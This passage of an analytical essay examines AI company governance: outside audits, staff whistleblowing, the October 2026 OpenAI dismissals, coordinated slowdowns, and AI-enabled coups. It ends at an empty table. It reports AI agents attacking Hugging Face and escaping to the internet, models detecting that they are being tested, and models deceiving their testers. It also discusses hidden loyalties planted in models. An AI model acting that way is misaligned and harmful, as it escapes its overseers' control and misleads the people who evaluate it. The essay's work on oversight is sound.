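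Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues made the fullest case for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In an audit as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more can't replace audits, because many of the details are legitimately secret and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. People already rely on third parties to check company accounts, food and consumer products, and AI gets less scrutiny than any of these.

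They propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors spend limited time on particular systems and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR's October review would rank near the bottom of this scale or below it, and its embedded team should rank well above that. The labels would be useful for the White House accord, because its word "auditor" could cover either arrangement.

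Brundage runs a nonprofit that promotes auditing, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The usual objection is that audits become a formality. A company pays for a certificate, the auditor wants to be hired again, and the public ends up more confident than it would have been without an audit. Financial auditing has produced enough scandals to make this objection plausible, and it is one of the few claims in this area that researchers have tested with a proper experiment.

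### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories and not others, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

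Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new auditing rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, each factory had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being paid by the factory. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

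Under the old rules, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

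The factories then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator. The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat visits.

### How much of this applies to AI

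The incentive problem in Gujarat's factory audits should carry over fairly well to AI. Under the accord, six companies will select and pay the people who check them, the same arrangement that led to flattering audits in Gujarat. Outright fabrication should be rarer, because AI developers have more reputation to lose than the factories did and some of their evaluators took the job because they fear the technology. But that would not prevent the milder effects that METR has described in its own work.

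A central pool would be easy to copy, since the six companies could pay into a fund that somebody else controls. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because Gujarat had many competent auditors but very few organisations can assess a frontier model. A lottery between METR and an accounting firm new to the subject might produce a worse audit than letting the company choose METR.

Measurement is the larger difficulty. The repeat visits worked because a second engineer could test the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. Few measurements of AI can be checked this way. Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and difficult to reproduce, and that results can shift with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice, according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Its risk report acknowledges that models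 may detect that they are being tested more often than the company believes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If two evaluators disagree about such a model, nobody can infer that one of them is dishonest, so there would be no basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy.

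A model can also become more capable after it is tested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, show in *Position* how users can get more from a model without retraining it, by giving it more computing time, better software tools or restricted data. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An audit of a single model before release can therefore go out of date even if the model itself hasn't changed. They recommend overseeing the companies and the systems built on their models too, which is also a reason to keep evaluators on site.

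Some questions about an AI company have definite answers. An auditor can establish whether the biological weapons filters were running, whether monitors covered a particular test, or who approved restarting it. Two honest auditors with the same logs should agree, and a third could check their findings. The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, and OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations without the monitors it already had, so audits of this kind would have found problems. Evaluators could then report contested judgements about whether a model is misaligned with the reasoning and disagreements included, instead of giving a pass or fail.

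Gujarat's auditors also reported to a state regulator that could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. The factories most likely to provoke these penalties cleaned up the most. An equally truthful report on an American AI developer goes to the company's own board and, where the terms allow, to the public. Anthropic delayed its next training run shortly after METR's November findings, but Anthropic's leaders made that decision, and no outsider could have required the delay.

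## Staff who report problems

Directors and outside evaluators learn most of what they know about an AI laboratory from the people who work there. An engineer who runs a test sees an odd result the day it happens, but a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or a trustee at Anthropic hears of it only if somebody decides to mention it. Managers also control most of what part-time overseers read. Even an evaluator who works in the building needs someone to point out which logs are worth reading.

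OpenAI's staff reported the weakness behind its worst incident, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, months before it happened. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report of September 2026, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time, and the employees said no new safeguards followed. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve its security faster.

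### Where a warning can stop

A worried researcher normally tells a manager first. The manager may think the researcher is wrong, or may be judged on whether the model ships on time. If the manager passes the warning on, it goes to a safety team. At OpenAI that team has been the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It took over all safety governance in 2025, and its leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group advises executives, who can overrule it. The two employees emailed executives directly, and their emails apparently went no further.

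Staff can go next to the board, and then to the regulator, who may have legal power but little idea what to ask for. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. An insider who could name the right document would help him more than another subpoena. The last resort is the press, which can embarrass a company into acting but often can't check a technical claim. An employee who talks to reporters also risks breaking a confidentiality agreement.

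Suppose a warning has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each passes it on 80 percent of the time. The warning then reaches the board 41 percent of the time. Adding a direct line to a director that worked half the time would raise this to about 70 percent, provided that the same fear did not block both routes. But the people in between also filter out false alarms, which is useful because most odd results are harmless.

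Executives sometimes act on staff warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. This offers little reassurance, though, because the Hugging Face attack had already made executives much more willing to listen, and warnings are most useful before an accident confirms them.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on how much outsiders depend on staff to report problems comes from accounting scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases that companies' own managers and boards had not brought to light, more than any official watchdog. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each,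 auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, 7 percent.

In 82 percent of the cases where an employee whistleblower's name became known, that person was fired, left under pressure or ended up with a very different job. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

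The study covers only frauds that were discovered, and its findings may not apply to dangerous experiments that involve no fraud. If anything, uncovering problems at AI laboratories should depend more heavily on staff. Fraud eventually shows up in a company's accounts, and investors who bet against its shares can profit from finding it, whereas a badly monitored test that happens to end well leaves no evidence for outsiders to find.

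### The right to warn

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI released most former employees from them. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said that former staff were free to raise safety concerns.

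In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to stop penalising criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed.

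The companies dropped the gag clauses but didn't accept the rest in full. Confidentiality agreements remain, and some of them protect real secrets. OpenAI's staff also have more to lose, because the company's valuation rose roughly tenfold between early 2024 and March 2026. A stake like Kokotajlo's would now be worth perhaps $20 million before dilution. OpenAI may no longer threaten equity that people have already earned, but anyone it fires stops earning more.

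### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, readable enough for people to monitor. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On September 1 The Information had reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI's security staff afterwards asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief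 scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Investigators suspected that he was the leaker. He denies it, and the three deny having given him or anyone else outside the company confidential information.

Greenblatt had also been hired to help analyse the logs for the METR investigation, so Korbak had an official reason to talk to the man his employer suspected. Korbak says an OpenAI manager told him the company was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

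Balesni had been promoting an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. Wang was told she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove that access. They add that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

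OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They added that the investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal especially unclear.

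A company that had found a real breach might be unable to describe it without revealing the secret or risking a lawsuit, but a company that wanted to get rid of critics would give the same explanation. OpenAI's public statements therefore can't establish whether the three researchers committed a breach. Their sincerity can't either, because they may have honestly misjudged rules that they say OpenAI was still writing. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. No reply or independent finding had become public by early December. OpenAI could let someone outside management read the file and publish only a conclusion.

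Other staff have lost their jobs in similar disputes. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him in 2025 just before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). People who lose their jobs often blame their employer's motives, so these accusations prove little,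 but a judge may eventually examine the evidence in Kim's case.

The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak and Wang are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But embedded evaluators need frank conversations as much as access to logs, and a researcher who can't tell which conversations are allowed has a reason to avoid them all.

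The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it does not seem to have done so. Later that month OpenAI said it had run a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings. The three had also asked for a clear written rule on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and he regards the quality of those rules as an early test.

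### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. His post drew more than 125 million views. He left after four months, before any of his equity vested, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

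Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed with much of this and stayed at the company. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from present models low (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

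Coxon's exit got far more attention, and within days the heads of both companies had endorsed slowing down. But by leaving he lost the ability to see what happens inside, while Hubinger can still see the next problem and object to it. It counts in Anthropic's favour that a senior employee could write such a thing and keep his job, but less than it seems to, because OpenAI tolerated the same kind of talk. Balesni had also put the risk of extinction above 10 percent while working there, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI says it fired them over how they handled information. Employees can express general alarm without revealing secrets, and may even be agreeing with the chief executive. But boards and regulators need details, such as which test ran without a monitor, and confidentiality rules restrict what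 employees can say about those.

Employees have some protection when many of them speak up together. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang promoted a petition for slower AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed it. A company can't easily dismiss 394 people, but a warning about one experiment may have only two or three possible authors.

### What the law protects

No US federal law specifically protects AI workers who report problems. California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, protects some of them. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of its AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill, would go further than either in some respects.

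| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Senate bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
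| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | The company or the federal government |
| Main gap | Contractors, most other staff, and reports to private evaluators or the press | Dangers that break no EU rule | Congress has not passed it |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack would have had trouble arguing that it met this standard. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the Senate bill's test of "substantial and specific" danger, because federal law has used it for government employees for decades and courts haven't required a looming catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law protects some staff whom SB 53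 doesn't, but only if they report that their employer is breaking the law.

The list of permitted recipients matters in the OpenAI dispute because METR is a private organisation. SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee who told METR about a danger, even though OpenAI had invited the group in. Companies are asking staff to be open with evaluators, but the law doesn't protect them if the company later decides they were too open.

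The Senate bill was still pending on November 5, after its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to rush it through in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and a Democratic colleague had also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was stuck in the Senate that month. A House proposal could weaken existing protections. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, including California's frontier safety law, according to the office of one of the proposal's authors (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on which terms survived.

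### Reaching the board without going through management

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the person who reported every month, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore already be receiving some warnings that executives would rather they didn't see. But the company runs the process, and quarterly reports can reach directors too late. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report that by May 26 OpenAI's models had reached the open internet and a team had noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later, in July.

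Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its safety policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's own conduct would go to a director. This is sensible but limited, because the officer is a member of staff and the promise did not include a way to report directly to the trustees, who have the least to lose if a report reveals a problem.

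The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed to protect investors after Enron collapsed, requires the audit committee of a listed company to have its own procedure for receiving anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. Since its November listing, Anthropic has therefore had to give an accountant who suspects false revenue figures a way to reach independent directors. No federal rule requires such a channel for a researcher who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers.

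Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision, so that a junior employee could object without management knowing who it was. They compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished. But an AI researcher may have only a suspicion, and acting on it could delay a training run for weeks, whereas a Toyota worker can usually point to the fault and the line restarts in minutes. Colleagues on a small team would also guess who had complained, so anonymity would have to be combined with a rule against dismissing anyone on the team until someone outside management had reviewed the reasons.

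## What a well-governed company still could not settle

Suppose an AI developer has fixed every weakness described so far. Its directors gain nothing from its profits and can halt a test as well as a release. Outside evaluators read the same logs as its own staff, and an engineer can warn the board without risking her job. Outsiders would have good reason to believe that the company would keep its promises, but they might still have good reason not to want it to build transformative AI.

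A kept promise protects the public only if the promise was adequate. People who argue about whether to trust a developer often confuse whether it will keep its commitments with whether those commitments are adequate. Suppose a company has a 95 percent chance of keeping its safety commitments, and those commitments, if kept, have a 60 percent chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe. The chance that they protect the public is then 57 percent. Better governance that raised the first figure to 99 percent would add only about two percentage points. Raising the second figure would depend mostly on things outside the company.

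### If a rival carries on

Many people inside the industry share Fried and Reiter's worry that "unguarded" rivals will take over any profitable work a company with mission guardians gives up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together.

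Dario Amodei signed that statement, and on September 12 he published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. Evaluators would come first, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

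His main rivals endorsed this within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", though the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release.

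None of the four named a speed or a date. The only firm commitment that day came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to let evaluators in. Other leaders rejected a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg said that market forces would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their talk was just a bid for rules that would favour them.

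A board that cared only about the mission might still turn down that dare. Suppose the directors of developer A want only for transformative AI to turn out well, and they think another developer, B, is somewhat more reckless than they are. The table gives their estimates of the chance of a good outcome, using invented numbers.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 95% | 75% |
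| **A continues** | 85% | 80% |

If B pauses, A's directors want to pause too. If B will continue whatever A does, they prefer to continue, because pausing would leave B, which they consider more reckless, alone at the front. If B's directors are just as devoted to the mission and think the same of A, both companies continue and end up at 80 percent, although both boards would prefer 95. Nobody has been greedy or broken a promise, so replacing the directors with better ones would not help.

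The best reply is that one company's restraint can change what the other does. If A's pause leads B to pause with probability *r*, A can expect 75 + 20*r*, which exceeds 80 when *r* is above 25 percent. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 75 if A pauses alone. If B would work more carefully without a competitor close behind, the true figure might be 82, and A should then pause whatever B does. Every developer can believe that its rivals are more reckless, which is flattering and good for business, but they can't all be right, so a board should want evidence from someone other than the company's executives.

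Good governance at one company would not settle how likely its rivals are to follow its example. Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman adopted the idea of embedded evaluators two and a half hours after Amodei published it. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older controls, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost every one began with a single party adopting a single rule. But a rule that one party adopted and nobody copied would be unlikely to make the list, so the finding is weaker evidence that rivals will follow than it seems. The practices that AI developers have copied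 from one another so far are also much less demanding than a long pause.

Amodei also admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own standards are too low, because rivals then copy inadequate precautions and also race harder.

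Short pauses are easier than long ones. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training without any promise from its competitors. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman saying the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI still released Astra a few weeks later. A developer that is a few months ahead can lose a few weeks and stay ahead, so the competition objection applies mainly to pauses that last longer than the lead.

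Longer pauses would need an agreement and a way for each company to check that the others were keeping it. Good governance helps because evaluators who can see inside B give A's directors a reason to believe that B has stopped. Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Competition law may get in the way, since rivals who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei wants the government to remove this obstacle. Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

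The same problem arises between countries. Amodei wrote that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A trustee who accepts this could in good conscience vote to continue, believing that this serves the mission. Neither government has shown much interest in an agreement to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Donald Trump answering that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

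Fear of China may still be a poor argument against modest precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate excludes a complete pause, which most supporters want only if China pauses too.

### If the directors cannot tell

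In November Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replied that he saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. Directors with perfect motives would have the same difficulty, because the available tests often don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. METR doubted that its own review of Anthropic would have detected a higher risk.

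Scientists on a UN panel have warned that safeguards designed today may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. The panel also thought that stopping the Hugging Face attack gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree that the science is immature. On November 22 he proposed that developers accept common limits on their models until people can better understand and monitor them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

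A board that can't tell whether a model is safe can still choose a default. It can let work continue until someone demonstrates a danger, or halt work until the developer shows that it is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators work under the second rule and have to make a "safety case". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests asking for one before the largest training runs. This is a good rule, but applied strictly it might stop all work on the most capable models, since perhaps nobody could make the case today. A company that adopted it alone would then pause while its rival continued, which is the worst outcome in the table.

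Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the difficulty. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Directors could enforce a perplexity limit without knowing whether a model was honest. But skill at prediction is only loosely related to danger. Training by trial and error can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. Pachocki also mentions other measurements, and he hasn't said where the first limit should be.

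Extra time might also produce the missing knowledge. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how companies use the time. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause. A company could instead use a pause to prepare a bigger training run, and its board is well placed to find out which it is doing.

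### Who gave them the right to decide?

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors, and nobody outside voted for them. Even if they are sincere and unusually capable, that doesn't give them the right to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. A surgeon who is right that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still objects to letting the AI industry shape its own rules. Amodei himself wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

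Boards of carmakers and drug companies also impose risks on strangers, and hardly anyone demands that the public elect those boards. But legislators have set limits on those risks, and people who are harmed can sue. AI developers face few such limits, and no court could compensate the victims of the kind of catastrophe these developers' leaders describe.

The objection counts more heavily against going ahead than against stopping, since a company needs a strong justification for endangering strangers, while the public isn't normally entitled to a new product. But delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who are ill now would have good reason to resent a long pause. It seems that the public, rather than a company, should decide how to weigh their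 interests against the danger.

Under the system of public authority Belfield describes, governments would approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. They would then decide on release after independent tests. Companies that refused would lose access to the advanced chips they need, and an international agency would check that each country was applying its rules. A law of this kind could also make B pause, which A's directors have no power to do. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson from their time on OpenAI's board, and Amodei now writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

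Karpf suspects that Amodei's proposals would all help Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when he made them. A leading company does gain if everyone has to slow down at once. But the outline for legislation that Amodei published in November is some evidence against this. It would let states impose stricter rules than federal law on Anthropic and its rivals in most areas, and would keep these companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules.

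Governments have serious weaknesses of their own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments also lack expertise, partly because they pay too little. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, far more than most public agencies can offer. A legislature could fund higher salaries, perhaps through a compulsory fee on developers.

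The worry that a legitimate government may choose to go faster is harder to answer. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. The Democrats' victories in the November elections make new rules more likely, but voters could also reverse those rules, and an elected government can take a reckless gamble as easily as a board can. Americans make up only about 4 percent of the people who would bear the risk. Belfield's most ambitious idea is for the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs together, which he thinks would be more legitimate than a project led by technology companies or by one country. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, while Amodei gave a timeframe of six to twelve months in his warning about the internet.

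### Leaders whom nobody can remove

Through Founder LLC, Anthropic's founders hold much of the power that investors would normally have. Investors can push a company to cut corners, but they will also often try to remove a leader who gambles the business on a personal ambition. Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals", and the phrase fits a founder with voting control at least as well. Trustees with no shares are hard to tempt with money, but that does little to stop a founder who has plenty of money and wants something else.

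Staff could resist such a founder by threatening to leave, as about 700 OpenAI employees did in a letter to their board in 2023. But the threat works only while the company needs them. Amodei says that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. If it also comes to do most of the research, threats to leave will be much less effective.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this reasoning much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, people seizing power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do those jobs would make that cooperation unnecessary. Davidson and his colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into models that an army or government later adopts, and those models might pass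 it on to their successors. Or a few people at one developer could keep exclusive access to the systems best at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

There is no evidence that any current leader of an AI company is planning this. But the arrangements also have to work for their successors, and for a sincere leader who comes to believe that taking control is the only way to stop someone worse from doing it. A mission to save humanity from careless rivals could make that belief easier to hold.

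Governance can reduce the danger if it constrains the company's leaders. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own executives, and let outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties. A board could require two people from different parts of the company to approve any change in what its most capable model is trained to obey, and keep a log for evaluators. Business Standard reports that Musk has suggested letting competitors examine one another's models before release. Competitors would have a strong incentive to look for hidden loyalties, but a review before release would not cover models that a company intends to keep internal.

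Giving the government control instead would not remove the risk, because a president, who already commands an army, could attempt the same thing. Several developers under one law may therefore be safer than a single national project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also argued that a handful of entities must not control AI, although his company sells access to many developers' models and would benefit from a crowded market. But having more developers makes a joint pause harder. If each had a 90 percent chance of joining, independently of the others, two developers would both join 81 percent of the time, but all eight in a group of eight would join only 43 percent of the time.

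## What a sufficient arrangement would contain

When Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He wrote in the same statement that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". To meet that standard, a company's governance has to leave evidence that outsiders can check.

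A sufficient arrangement, as the term is used here, would give outsiders good reason to believe that a company will keep its safety promises when doing so is costly. It would not make those promises adequate or cause a rival to slow down.

### Provisions and proof

The five-question test for any overseer becomes a list of requirements when each question is matched with a provision, evidence that the provision exists, and evidence that it works. Companies often describe a provision, less often publish the document that creates it, and hardly ever publish what happened when someone used it.

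| Requirement | Provision | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
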